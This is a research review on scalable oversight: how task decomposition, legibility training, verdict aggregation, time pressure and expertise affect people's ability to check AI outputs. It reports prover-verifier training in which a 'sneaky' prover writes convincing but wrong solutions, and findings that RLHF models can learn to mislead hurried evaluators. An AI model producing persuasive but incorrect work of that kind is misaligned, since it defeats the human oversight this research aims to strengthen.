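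Splitting a book into parts can lose far more context than splitting a film review. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels that few people would have time to read for the purpose. A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book.

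People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries it had written. They judged each summary against the text the model had been given, which was a passage from the book at the lowest level and the model's earlier summaries at every higher level.

The method saved a lot of time. People took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to write a summary. Together, these took more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time needed for 100,000 small tasks, people could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

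Someone who wanted to check one book's summary thoroughly would lose most of that saving. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took about 1.5 more. At that pace, checking all 200 passages would take over 13 hours, which is as long as it takes to read and summarise the book. A sample of the parts could be enough for training, because correcting one summary can improve how the model writes others. But a reader who checks only a sample of one book's parts could easily miss the passage the model got wrong.

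Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular new books in full and rate the final summaries from 1 to 7. The readers gave a 6 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to just over 15%. On average, they rated the model's summaries well below those written by people.

The final summaries also received significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any of the smaller steps, so a person who averaged the ratings of the parts would have overrated the summary of the whole book. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to errors that build up from one level to the next. People rating a higher-level summary can't see the book, so they have to treat any mistake in the summaries below it as correct. Raters also agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

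Some of the errors were impossible to spot by reading only one part. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, called it a marriage proposal, and a person reading the same passage might well have agreed. A detail in a mystery novel can seem trivial until the ending explains it. Resentment between two characters may build through remarks that are each too minor for a chapter summary, so every summary can be reasonable and together they can still miss a theme of the whole book.

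Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the original text when a summary seemed confusing, but they didn't, partly because their models could read only a short stretch of text at a time. They also point out that a reader who doubts a fact in the final summary can trace it down the tree of summaries to the passage it came from. This doesn't help the reader notice what the summary left out.

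### Does it matter how the work is split?

In both of these experiments, the researchers settled how to split the work without measuring which splits helped people most. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, made that measurement the basis of their method. They had GPT-4 write programs for competition problems and then reorganise each program into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. Programmers tried to repair the faulty ones, and the researchers scored each split by its assistive value:

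$$\eta = \int_0^T q(t)\,dt$$

Here *q*(*t*) is the share of test cases that the program passes after someone has worked on it for time *t*. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at the start of a 30-minute session. If a programmer fixes it completely after 10 minutes, the score is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If the fix takes 20 minutes, the score is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 18. A split therefore scores higher if it helps people finish the repair or finish it sooner.

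The programmers also explained how each split had helped or hindered them. Wen and colleagues gave language models five examples, each pairing a better split with a worse one and including these comments. The models then criticised new splits, revised them and picked the one likely to help most.

The final test used 30 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong. Of the 30 programmers in the study, 11 were experts, including six medallists in informatics olympiads. The other 19 were non-experts who could solve medium-level problems but rarely hard ones.

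| | Fully repaired, original program | Fully repaired, split program | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% | 2.4 times |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% | 3.3 times |

Non-experts given programs split into parts repaired slightly more of them than experts given the unsplit programs. The non-experts' repairs passed 68% of test cases after 12 minutes, compared with 40 minutes when the programs weren't split. Nearly all of the benefit came on hard problems, which is consistent with the idea that structure matters more when people can't easily understand the whole program.

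Wen and colleagues also tried splitting programs with a mechanical rule that put every loop and every if-statement in its own function. This rule produced the most pieces and the simplest ones, but people repaired programs less well with it than with the learned splits.

People also could not recognise a good split. When shown two splits of the same program, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples. In Lim's comparison of formats, people's preferences also predicted performance poorly.

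In individual cases, a good split helped people notice omissions. One program had two special cases in functions named `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles`. People saw the two names side by side and quickly realised that a third special case was missing. In another program, the functions made it obvious that the code handled each door in a puzzle separately, although the problem linked the doors. Both errors concerned the program as a whole, and people could spot them because the function names gave an outline of it.

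People in this experiment were asked to debug programs that were all faulty, so the results don't show that they became better at deciding whether to accept a program. They could also submit their repairs and see how many tests passed, so they didn't have to rely on their own judgment to know when they had finished. Wen and colleagues say they didn't test programs with the subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

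The researchers tested whether AI models could tell right programs from wrong ones. On one set of problems, GPT-4's accuracy at judging its own programs rose from 10.2% to 42.9% with the learned splits. Those percentages match 10 and 42 out of 98, the number of wrong programs in the set. If the test used only wrong programs, the improvement could mean that GPT-4 had become better at spotting errors or just more likely to call any program wrong.

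### Can a model learn to write work that is easier to check?

Another approach leaves the work in one piece and trains the model to write it more clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became harder to follow, and late in training many were unintelligible. People judging the solutions became slower and less accurate.

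The researchers then trained two models against each other. The first, called the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It earned rewards for correct, convincing solutions in the helpful role and for wrong but convincing ones in the "sneaky" role. The second, a much smaller model called the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on examples that included the latest deceptive solutions. They reasoned that if a weak model can check a solution, a person in a hurry may be able to check it too.

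To test this, 75 people judged solutions with a limit of 45 seconds each. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgments. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so they couldn't raise their accuracy just by trusting the model more.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were only as easy to judge as those the model had written before this training, but many more of them were correct.

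The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

Early deceptive solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones tended to have a single flaw in otherwise sound reasoning, such as the wrong equation for a sentence in the problem. In a pilot with only ten people, participants became worse at judging the deceptive solutions over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could also explain the decline, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

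In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem in whatever way works best. The other, a translator, rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the same answer.

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
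| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator barely reduced accuracy, but part of the advantage over the single model may have come from letting the solver reason step by step before the translator wrote anything. The single model had no chance to do this.

A translator that starts from an answer and argues for it produces text similar to the one-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, which people found helpful whether or not the answer was right. Kim and Lee's training partly guards against this by reducing the translator's reward when it defends a wrong answer from the solver very convincingly. That works in training because the correct answers are known, but it is uncertain whether the translator would also defend wrong answers less convincingly on new problems. Kim and Lee did no experiments with people,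 so it is also unknown whether the translated solutions are easier for a person to judge.

### Isolation and repair

The four main experiments gave evaluators very different jobs:

| | Who chose the split | Did people judge parts in isolation? | What could people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Someone who had read the whole review | Yes | Rate how likely one step was to be true |
| Wu and colleagues | A fixed algorithm | Yes, though they could see summaries of earlier parts | Compare summaries or write their own |
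| Wen and colleagues | AI models that had learned from people's repairs | No | Repair the program and run tests |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Nobody; the model wrote one continuous solution | No | Judge the whole solution right or wrong |

In both experiments that isolated the parts, judges lacked the context they needed to notice a misreading or a gap. That is a reason to let people see the rest of the work while they check a part. But isolation would also let many people share a task too large for any one of them. Neither Wen nor Kirchner tested work of that size. They used competition programs and school mathematics problems, which fit on a page or two.

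Letting people repair the work may also help them judge it. A programmer who changes a suspicious line and runs the tests finds out whether the suspicion was right, whereas Ought's judges could only give a number. But the programming experiment also differed from the others in its task, participants and method of splitting, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from repair. Giving people the same split programs without letting them run anything would help separate these effects.

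Other studies suggest that researchers should compare any such method with a simple alternative. In two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), several ways of helping people oversee an AI model did no better overall than letting them discuss the question with the model. None of the four experiments above compared its method with such a discussion. *Evalet* (2025) more directly compares reviewing AI outputs in fragments with reviewing them whole, but its participants were looking for common weaknesses across many outputs, not deciding whether one long answer was right.

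### How should the verdicts be combined?

Ought's results varied greatly with the rule for combining ratings, and researchers have since studied this step more closely. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a heart specialist may not know which disease a patient has but may be able to rule out a particular heart disease. The paper shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from many such partial verdicts.

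For example, suppose each question has four possible answers and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, each equally often. If the AI chooses the ruled-out answer on 10% of the questions, it must be choosing a wrong answer on about 30%, so its accuracy is about 70%. People can use this estimate to decide how far to trust the system in general, but they can't tell whether a particular answer is right unless it's the one the expert ruled out.

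*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a harder case, in which AI agents do safety research and people have to decide from the results whether a new AI system is safe. As part of that decision, people might have to judge how relevant an experiment is to whether the system is secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about that even when they consider it separately. The paper argues that splitting the decision into parts is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

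It also warns that the results may share weaknesses. Suppose four studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 1 in 10,000. If all four rely on the same faulty test, it could be as high as 1 in 10. A person who carefully checks each study separately could still underestimate the chance of a missed danger by a factor of a thousand, because the connection between the studies isn't part of any single study.

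## How does the time allowed for checking change the result?

When people are short of time, they tend to stay with whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. Extra time helps them reject some wrong advice, mainly when they already know enough to spot the error. It is still unclear whether showing the reasoning helps more or less under a deadline. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied both the time limit and whether people saw the reasoning.

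### Four kinds of time

"Time" can mean four things in these experiments. A deadline limits how long people can check, as when Kirchner and colleagues allowed 45 seconds for each solution. Chosen time is how long people spend when they can stop whenever they like. A forced delay makes them wait before they can decide. Pace is how quickly the reasoning appears on the screen.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants chose to spend much less time on the AI's suggestion and its explanation when the suggestion matched their first choice. So they looked least closely when they and the AI might have made the same mistake.

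Taking longer doesn't always mean checking more carefully. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who saw the most persuasive text responded most slowly. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and hardly changed their accuracy.

A forced delay can make people either less or more willing to accept an AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes two ten-second delays. One made people wait after seeing the answer, and was meant to stop those who trusted the AI too much from accepting its answer hastily. The other showed a message that the AI was thinking, although it did no extra reasoning, and was meant to make people who trusted the AI too little more willing to accept its answer.

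The experiments in this section don't isolate the effect of how fast the reasoning appears. People might skip to the answer if a long trace appears faster than they can read it, while a slow one makes them wait, much as a forced delay would.

### Do deadlines make people accept more wrong advice?

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. It also gave a one-line reason that people could check against the rules, such as the alien having low blood pressure.

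In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Half of the groups saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien. The timer turned red when it ran out, but people could still answer. One group saw the AI's advice immediately, another gave their own answer first, a third saw a mixture, and a comparison group had no AI. The best medicine scored 1 and an inferior one scored 0.5.

| | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Followed wrong or inferior advice, no timer | Followed wrong or inferior advice, timer |
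|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

With the timer, people who saw the advice first followed much more of the AI's bad advice (p = 0.008). Their average score fell by only 0.03, partly because most of the advice was good and choosing an inferior medicine still earned half a point.

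Relying on the AI more may have been sensible under the timer. At these speeds, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with the timer and 16 without it, and score about 22 points instead of 12. They would also lose about 8 points to mistakes instead of 4. Getting more done with more mistakes could be worthwhile when sorting emails but very harmful when prescribing real medicines.

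Every group that received AI advice also saw the reason for it, so the experiment couldn't test whether the reason strengthened or weakened the timer's effect. The results show that people can follow more bad advice under time pressure even when the explanation is short and easy to check.

A smaller study of pathology, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found a similar tendency. It measured how closely people's estimates followed the AI's advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, based on 280 judgments in each condition. The comparison is only descriptive and doesn't separate right advice from wrong.

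### The answer that comes first

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to form their own answer from the time they then had to consider the AI's suggestion. In tasks involving spatial reasoning and estimating counts, people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to consider its suggestion, so less time doesn't always make people follow the AI more. The effect of the time they had for their first answer depended on the task.

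Both results make sense if hurried people stay with the answer they already have. In the alien task, people who saw the advice first started from the AI's answer and needed time to move away from it. Participants in the experiment by Cao and colleagues needed time to be persuaded because they started from their own answer.

This explanation has some support from research on anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer available and adjust it too little. But it doesn't explain everything, because the timer still slightly increased how often people followed bad advice when Swaroop and colleagues asked them to answer first. The timer covered both stages, so people may have rushed their own answers and had less confidence in them.

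The effect of a deadline on oversight therefore depends on which part of the work it shortens. Evaluators who have little time to study the problem before the AI's answer appears may never form a view that would help them resist it, while those who have little time afterwards may ignore good reasoning that would have corrected their mistake.

### Does more time help?

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether a student would pass a class, giving them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. People saw facts about the student, such as absences and past failures, and the AI's prediction, but no explanation. The researchers planted errors by reversing eight of the AI's correct predictions.

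People accepted 52% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds to check and 33% when they had 25. The estimated improvement was about 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 27. Participants couldn't move on early, so the result combines the effects of a longer deadline and a longer forced delay.

Extra time made little difference to how people judged the other 28 predictions. They disagreed with only about 10% of them at every time limit, although the paper's figures imply that seven were wrong. The planted errors contradicted evidence that people had learned to read in training, so extra time helped people apply what they knew. The AI's own mistakes were probably harder to recognise, and extra time couldn't give people any knowledge they lacked.

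The researchers then tested whether people should spend more time on predictions the AI was unsure about. They proved that doing so is the best way to divide a fixed amount of time if extra time improves accuracy on uncertain predictions and reduces it on confident ones. In a second experiment, 479 people had 25 seconds for each uncertain prediction and 10 seconds for each confident one. One group also saw the AI's confidence labelled as high or low.

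| Group | Correct, all predictions | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, always 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| About 18 seconds for every prediction | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| More time when the AI was unsure, with its confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

More time alone made almost no difference. When they also saw a label giving the AI's confidence, people did better on its low-confidence mistakes (p = 0.003), but still far worse than people who never saw its prediction. No group saw the confidence label without the special timing, so the label might have worked just as well alone.

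The policy also had drawbacks. Without the label, people agreed with 84% of the confident predictions, compared with 88% in the groups with constant or random timing. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that getting extra time only for the AI's weakest predictions made the AI seem worse than it was. Also, 30% of the confident predictions were wrong, so people got only 10 seconds to check each of six of the AI's 16 mistakes.

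### Reading arguments against the clock

The clearest test of whether written arguments help hurried readers used arguments written by people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 crowdworkers answered questions about passages of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and people had 90 seconds with the passage. Reading the whole passage would take about 20 minutes at 250 words a minute.

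Some people saw only the passage. Others also saw short quotations that supported each answer, and a third group saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answers, people were right 63–70% of the time with the passage alone, 72–74% with quotations, and 68–72% with quotations and arguments.

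The time limit doesn't seem to explain this. People who saw arguments took a median of 57 seconds, well under the limit. In pilot tests, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made very little difference to accuracy, especially for people who saw arguments. They were also about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument.

The team gave judges more time, five minutes per judgment, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The judges were the 16 best from a pilot group of 32. They saw either arguments and then counter-arguments, or only quotations each time, and they could decline to answer.

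| After the second round | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The arguments again did not help, and the small rise in wrong answers could be due to chance. When the payments encouraged people to answer only if they were at least 75% sure, they gave wrong answers about 13–14% of the time with or without arguments. A larger penalty for mistakes may therefore protect people from misleading arguments, but they also answered fewer questions correctly.

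These experiments don't involve advice from an AI, and people always saw a case for both answers. Someone who sees reasoning only for the AI's answer has less to compare it with.

### How should someone spend five minutes?

Reading the reasoning leaves less time for other ways of checking. In the pilot for the five-minute experiment, the best judges took a median of 73 seconds to judge the arguments and another 56 seconds for the counter-arguments. At that speed, someone with five minutes would use 43% of that time before opening the passage. *Less or More* (2025) found that explanations of recommendations on very small devices also delayed people's choices, but a structured explanation that was always visible added less than half as much time as an unstructured one.

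Suppose a tenant asks an AI system whether she can leave her flat in March without paying a fee. The system says yes and gives ten steps, each based on a different clause of a 5,000-word lease. It takes 20 seconds to read a step and another 40 seconds to find and read its clause. The tenant has five minutes, and the answer is wrong. She could:

- read all ten steps, then look up two of the clauses, with 20 seconds left to decide
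- read five steps and look up the clause for each one
- ignore the steps and read a quarter of the lease

The table shows her chance of finding the error in this invented example, assuming that she picks steps at random and recognises any error she sees. It also assumes that someone reading the lease could settle the question from a single clause, which might be anywhere in it.

| How she spends five minutes | One step contains a visible slip, such as a miscounted month | One step misreports its clause | The steps leave out the clause that matters |
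|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps, two clauses | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Five steps with their clauses | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A quarter of the lease | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Each method is best for one kind of error. Reading all the steps first works better than checking five of them against the lease only if visible slips are more than 60% as common as misreported clauses. Reading the lease works better than checking five steps against it only if more than half of the errors are missing clauses.

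Reading everything would be more useful if it helped her choose which clauses to look up. To match the second method on misreported clauses, her two choices would have to include the faulty step half of the time instead of 20%. A display could help by marking the steps that the conclusion depends on most, or by linking each step to its clause. If finding and reading a clause took 10 seconds, she could read all ten steps and check every clause in five minutes.

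### Why can an unhurried study mislead?

Half an hour is enough time for the tenant to read the whole lease and all ten steps, which takes under 24 minutes. Under the same assumptions, she would find any of the three errors with or without the steps. Researchers who gave people half an hour might conclude that the display makes no difference, although it largely determines which errors she finds when she has only five minutes.

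The time allowed can also change which of two methods works better. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to write an essay on whether a city should accept a company's offer. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a chatbot at different stages. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and good use of the sources.

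| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes to work, people who had the chatbot from the start did better than those who began alone, but with 30 minutes they did worse. The effect of when people got the chatbot depended on how long they had (p < 0.001). But the differences among the four 30-minute groups were not individually significant, so the evidence that early access does harm when people have plenty of time is weaker. People were also writing an essay rather than judging an AI's answer, and the study didn't vary whether they saw any reasoning.

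People outside a study can usually stop reading whenever they like, and nobody pays them to continue. Even with a generous limit, it is hard to predict how long they will take, as the 90-second reading experiment showed. Habits also affect how quickly people work. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without timers. Once they had worked with a timer, they stayed fast after it disappeared. Someone who reviews AI answers in a hurry all week may therefore not slow down for an important one, even with time to spare.

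Hurried checking can affect the AI as well as the reader. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reports that models trained on approval from evaluators with limited time can become more convincing without becoming more correct.

An experiment could study this by giving some people a realistic deadline and others ample time, and showing the AI's reasoning to half of each group. The reasoning might help more under a deadline, when people can't solve the problem themselves and only have time to check a drawn route or a linked clause. It might also help less, because people would have time to absorb the argument but not to test it.

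## Do experts benefit more than novices?

No experiment has convincingly shown that displayed reasoning helps experts more than novices. Experts often follow an AI system less readily, so they avoid some of its wrong answers but also miss some right ones. They can differ from novices in this way even when they see no reasoning. In the few studies that tested experts with and without displayed reasoning, it made little difference, and medical professionals still followed bad advice when the explanation pointed to something irrelevant.

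### What makes someone an expert?

Suppose a housing lawyer checks an AI's ten-step answer about a tenant's lease. She may know enough tenancy law to recognise a step that gets the law wrong. She may have enough experience with AI to expect a chatbot to misquote a clause sometimes. She may be familiar with this problem, having already read the lease and worked out her own answer. Or she may simply be confident in her expertise, whether or not she is good at interpreting leases.

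Studies measure expertise in different ways. Some compare people by their jobs and others by their past results or by how they rate themselves, so someone who counts as an expert in one study may not in another.

Displayed reasoning should be more useful to people who know the subject. The lawyer can spot a wrong notice period without looking it up, so checking takes her less effort. She may also notice that the steps never mention early termination, because she knows what such an answer should cover. The tenant would have to look up every step and would have no reason to suspect that one was missing.

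But the lawyer may skip the steps because she already has an answer, or reject a correct answer because it differs from hers. She also has less to gain if she would have judged the answer correctly without help. When Wen and colleagues gave programmers code split into parts, non-experts' repairs sped up more than experts'. Some of what experts know may also be unrelated to the steps, like the personality ratings in the hiring experiment.

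To compare these predictions, a study has to test both experts and novices, each with and without the reasoning. Suppose experts judge 80% of answers correctly with the reasoning and novices 70%. If experts also score 80% without it and novices score 60%, the reasoning helped only the novices, even though the experts still did better.

### Why did novices score higher than tutors?

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 adults from an online panel. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise had to be specific and credit the student's effort, so "Good job" would not count.

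Everyone judged 20 examples of praise in each of five conditions. In one they had no AI, in another they saw only GPT-4's verdict, and in a third they also saw its written reasons. In the other two they saw the relevant words highlighted, once with written reasons and once without. GPT-4's verdict was right for 16 of the 20 examples in each set.

The values of d′ and *c* below come from the paper's averages.

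| | Tutors, verdict only | Tutors, with reasons | Non-tutors, verdict only | Non-tutors, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 70.3% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 66.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Rejected right verdicts | 20.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| d′ | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| *c* | −0.62 | −0.84 | −0.90 | −1.02 |

Non-tutors were more accurate overall, although wrong verdicts misled them more often. To see how, take 100 examples for which the AI gives 80 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones, and people see only the verdict:

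| | Correct when the AI is right (of 80) | Correct when the AI is wrong (of 20) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 63.5 | 6.8 | 70.3 |
| Non-tutors | 69.3 | 4.9 | 74.2 |

In every 100 judgments, non-tutors gain 5.8 correct ones by following the AI more than tutors do when it is right, and lose 1.9 by following it more when it is wrong. If half of the AI's verdicts were wrong and people followed them at the same rates, tutors would do slightly better, with 56.7 correct judgments in 100 against 55.6 for non-tutors. Tutors would do better whenever the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. In the experiment, following every verdict would have produced 80% correct judgments, more than either group managed.

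The two groups had almost the same d′, so the tutors were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, only less willing to accept a verdict. The tutors also had no clear advantage in knowledge, since without AI they judged 69.6% of the examples correctly, compared with 71.4% for non-tutors. Everyone had studied guidelines on effective praise beforehand, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The study therefore compares people with and without tutoring experience, and provides little evidence about the effect of subject knowledge. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for non-tutors.

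Across tutors and non-tutors together, written reasons made people accept more wrong verdicts and reject fewer right ones (p = 0.004 for each), with no significant change in accuracy. Tutors seemed to change more than non-tutors. With the reasons, they accepted wrong verdicts about as often as non-tutors did without them. The reasons may have made tutors less cautious without helping them judge the verdicts.

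That interpretation is tentative, because Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the reasons affected tutors more than non-tutors. When people saw both written reasons and highlighting, the groups differed clearly again, with tutors accepting 71.8% of wrong verdicts and non-tutors 83.9%. The reasons also slowed both groups down. Tutors took 10.3 seconds per example instead of 5.9, and non-tutors took 11.9 instead of 6.9.

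### Do explanations help doctors?

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors who worked in internal or emergency medicine. The radiologists had specialist training in reading X-rays. The other doctors often read X-rays in their work but had little formal training in it.

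Each doctor reviewed eight chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. Some doctors read that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a radiologist, though a senior radiologist had prepared all of it. The analysis covered six of the eight cases.

With the arrows, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). The two gains may not really differ, even though only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the p-values, is roughly −5 to 9 points. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were right 94.6% of the time with arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI. On the hardest case,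 the arrows seemed to help them a lot too.

A more basic limitation of the study is that all of the advice was correct. Doctors gave their diagnosis by agreeing or disagreeing with the suggested one, so anyone who agreed was right. An arrow would raise their score whether it helped them see a disease or just made them trust the advice. Gaube and colleagues wanted to test an ideal case, and they point out that doctors in their earlier study often failed to reject wrong advice.

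*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) included bad AI advice. Its 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

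The researchers randomly assigned people to see an AI model's predictions alone or with heat maps marking the areas of the chest X-rays the model had relied on. Everyone saw three predictions from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The table shows how much accuracy changed from the 73.0% people achieved without AI.

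| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little, but most of the harm remained.

That is surprising, because the heat maps could show that something was wrong. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of them highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician would presumably reject a written argument that a patient has pneumonia because her bones are thin. But a heat map only marks part of an image, and the clinician has to work out what feature the model picked up there and whether it matters. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians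 have to understand what an explanation is communicating. The clinicians in the study may have known enough medicine to reject the bad predictions but had too little experience with heat maps to see the problem. Readers of a written chain of thought would not have this particular difficulty, so the result may not apply to them.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) also reports that heat maps added little for specialists. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with its predictions and visual explanations. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the explanations, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

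Neither of these studies included novices, but *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) compared ten lung-cancer specialists with ten less specialised doctors. Both groups predicted how patients would respond to treatment. When they saw the AI's predictions and explanations, the specialists correctly identified 83% of the patients whose disease was controlled, up from 68%, and the other doctors identified 90%, up from 77%. No doctor saw the predictions without the explanations, so the similar gains may have come from the predictions alone.

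### Does experience with AI protect people?

Doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses can still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

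The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six imaginary patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

| | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
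| First-choice diagnosis was right | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The effect was probably larger on the three cases with errors. If the whole 14-point drop in correct diagnoses came from those cases, doctors' accuracy on them fell by about 29 points. According to the medical digest NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who did may have been larger still.

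The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it doesn't show that the course was useless. It also didn't vary whether the doctors saw reasoning. They might have made more or fewer mistakes if they had seen only a suggested diagnosis.

Practice with particular AI systems may protect people better than a general course. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI teammates before a game. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw each AI's answer with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% for the teams' first answers to 81.7% for their final answers.

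When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Unlike the doctors, they could watch their AI teammates succeed and fail. But each game had its own theme, so differences in the questions could explain some of the improvement.

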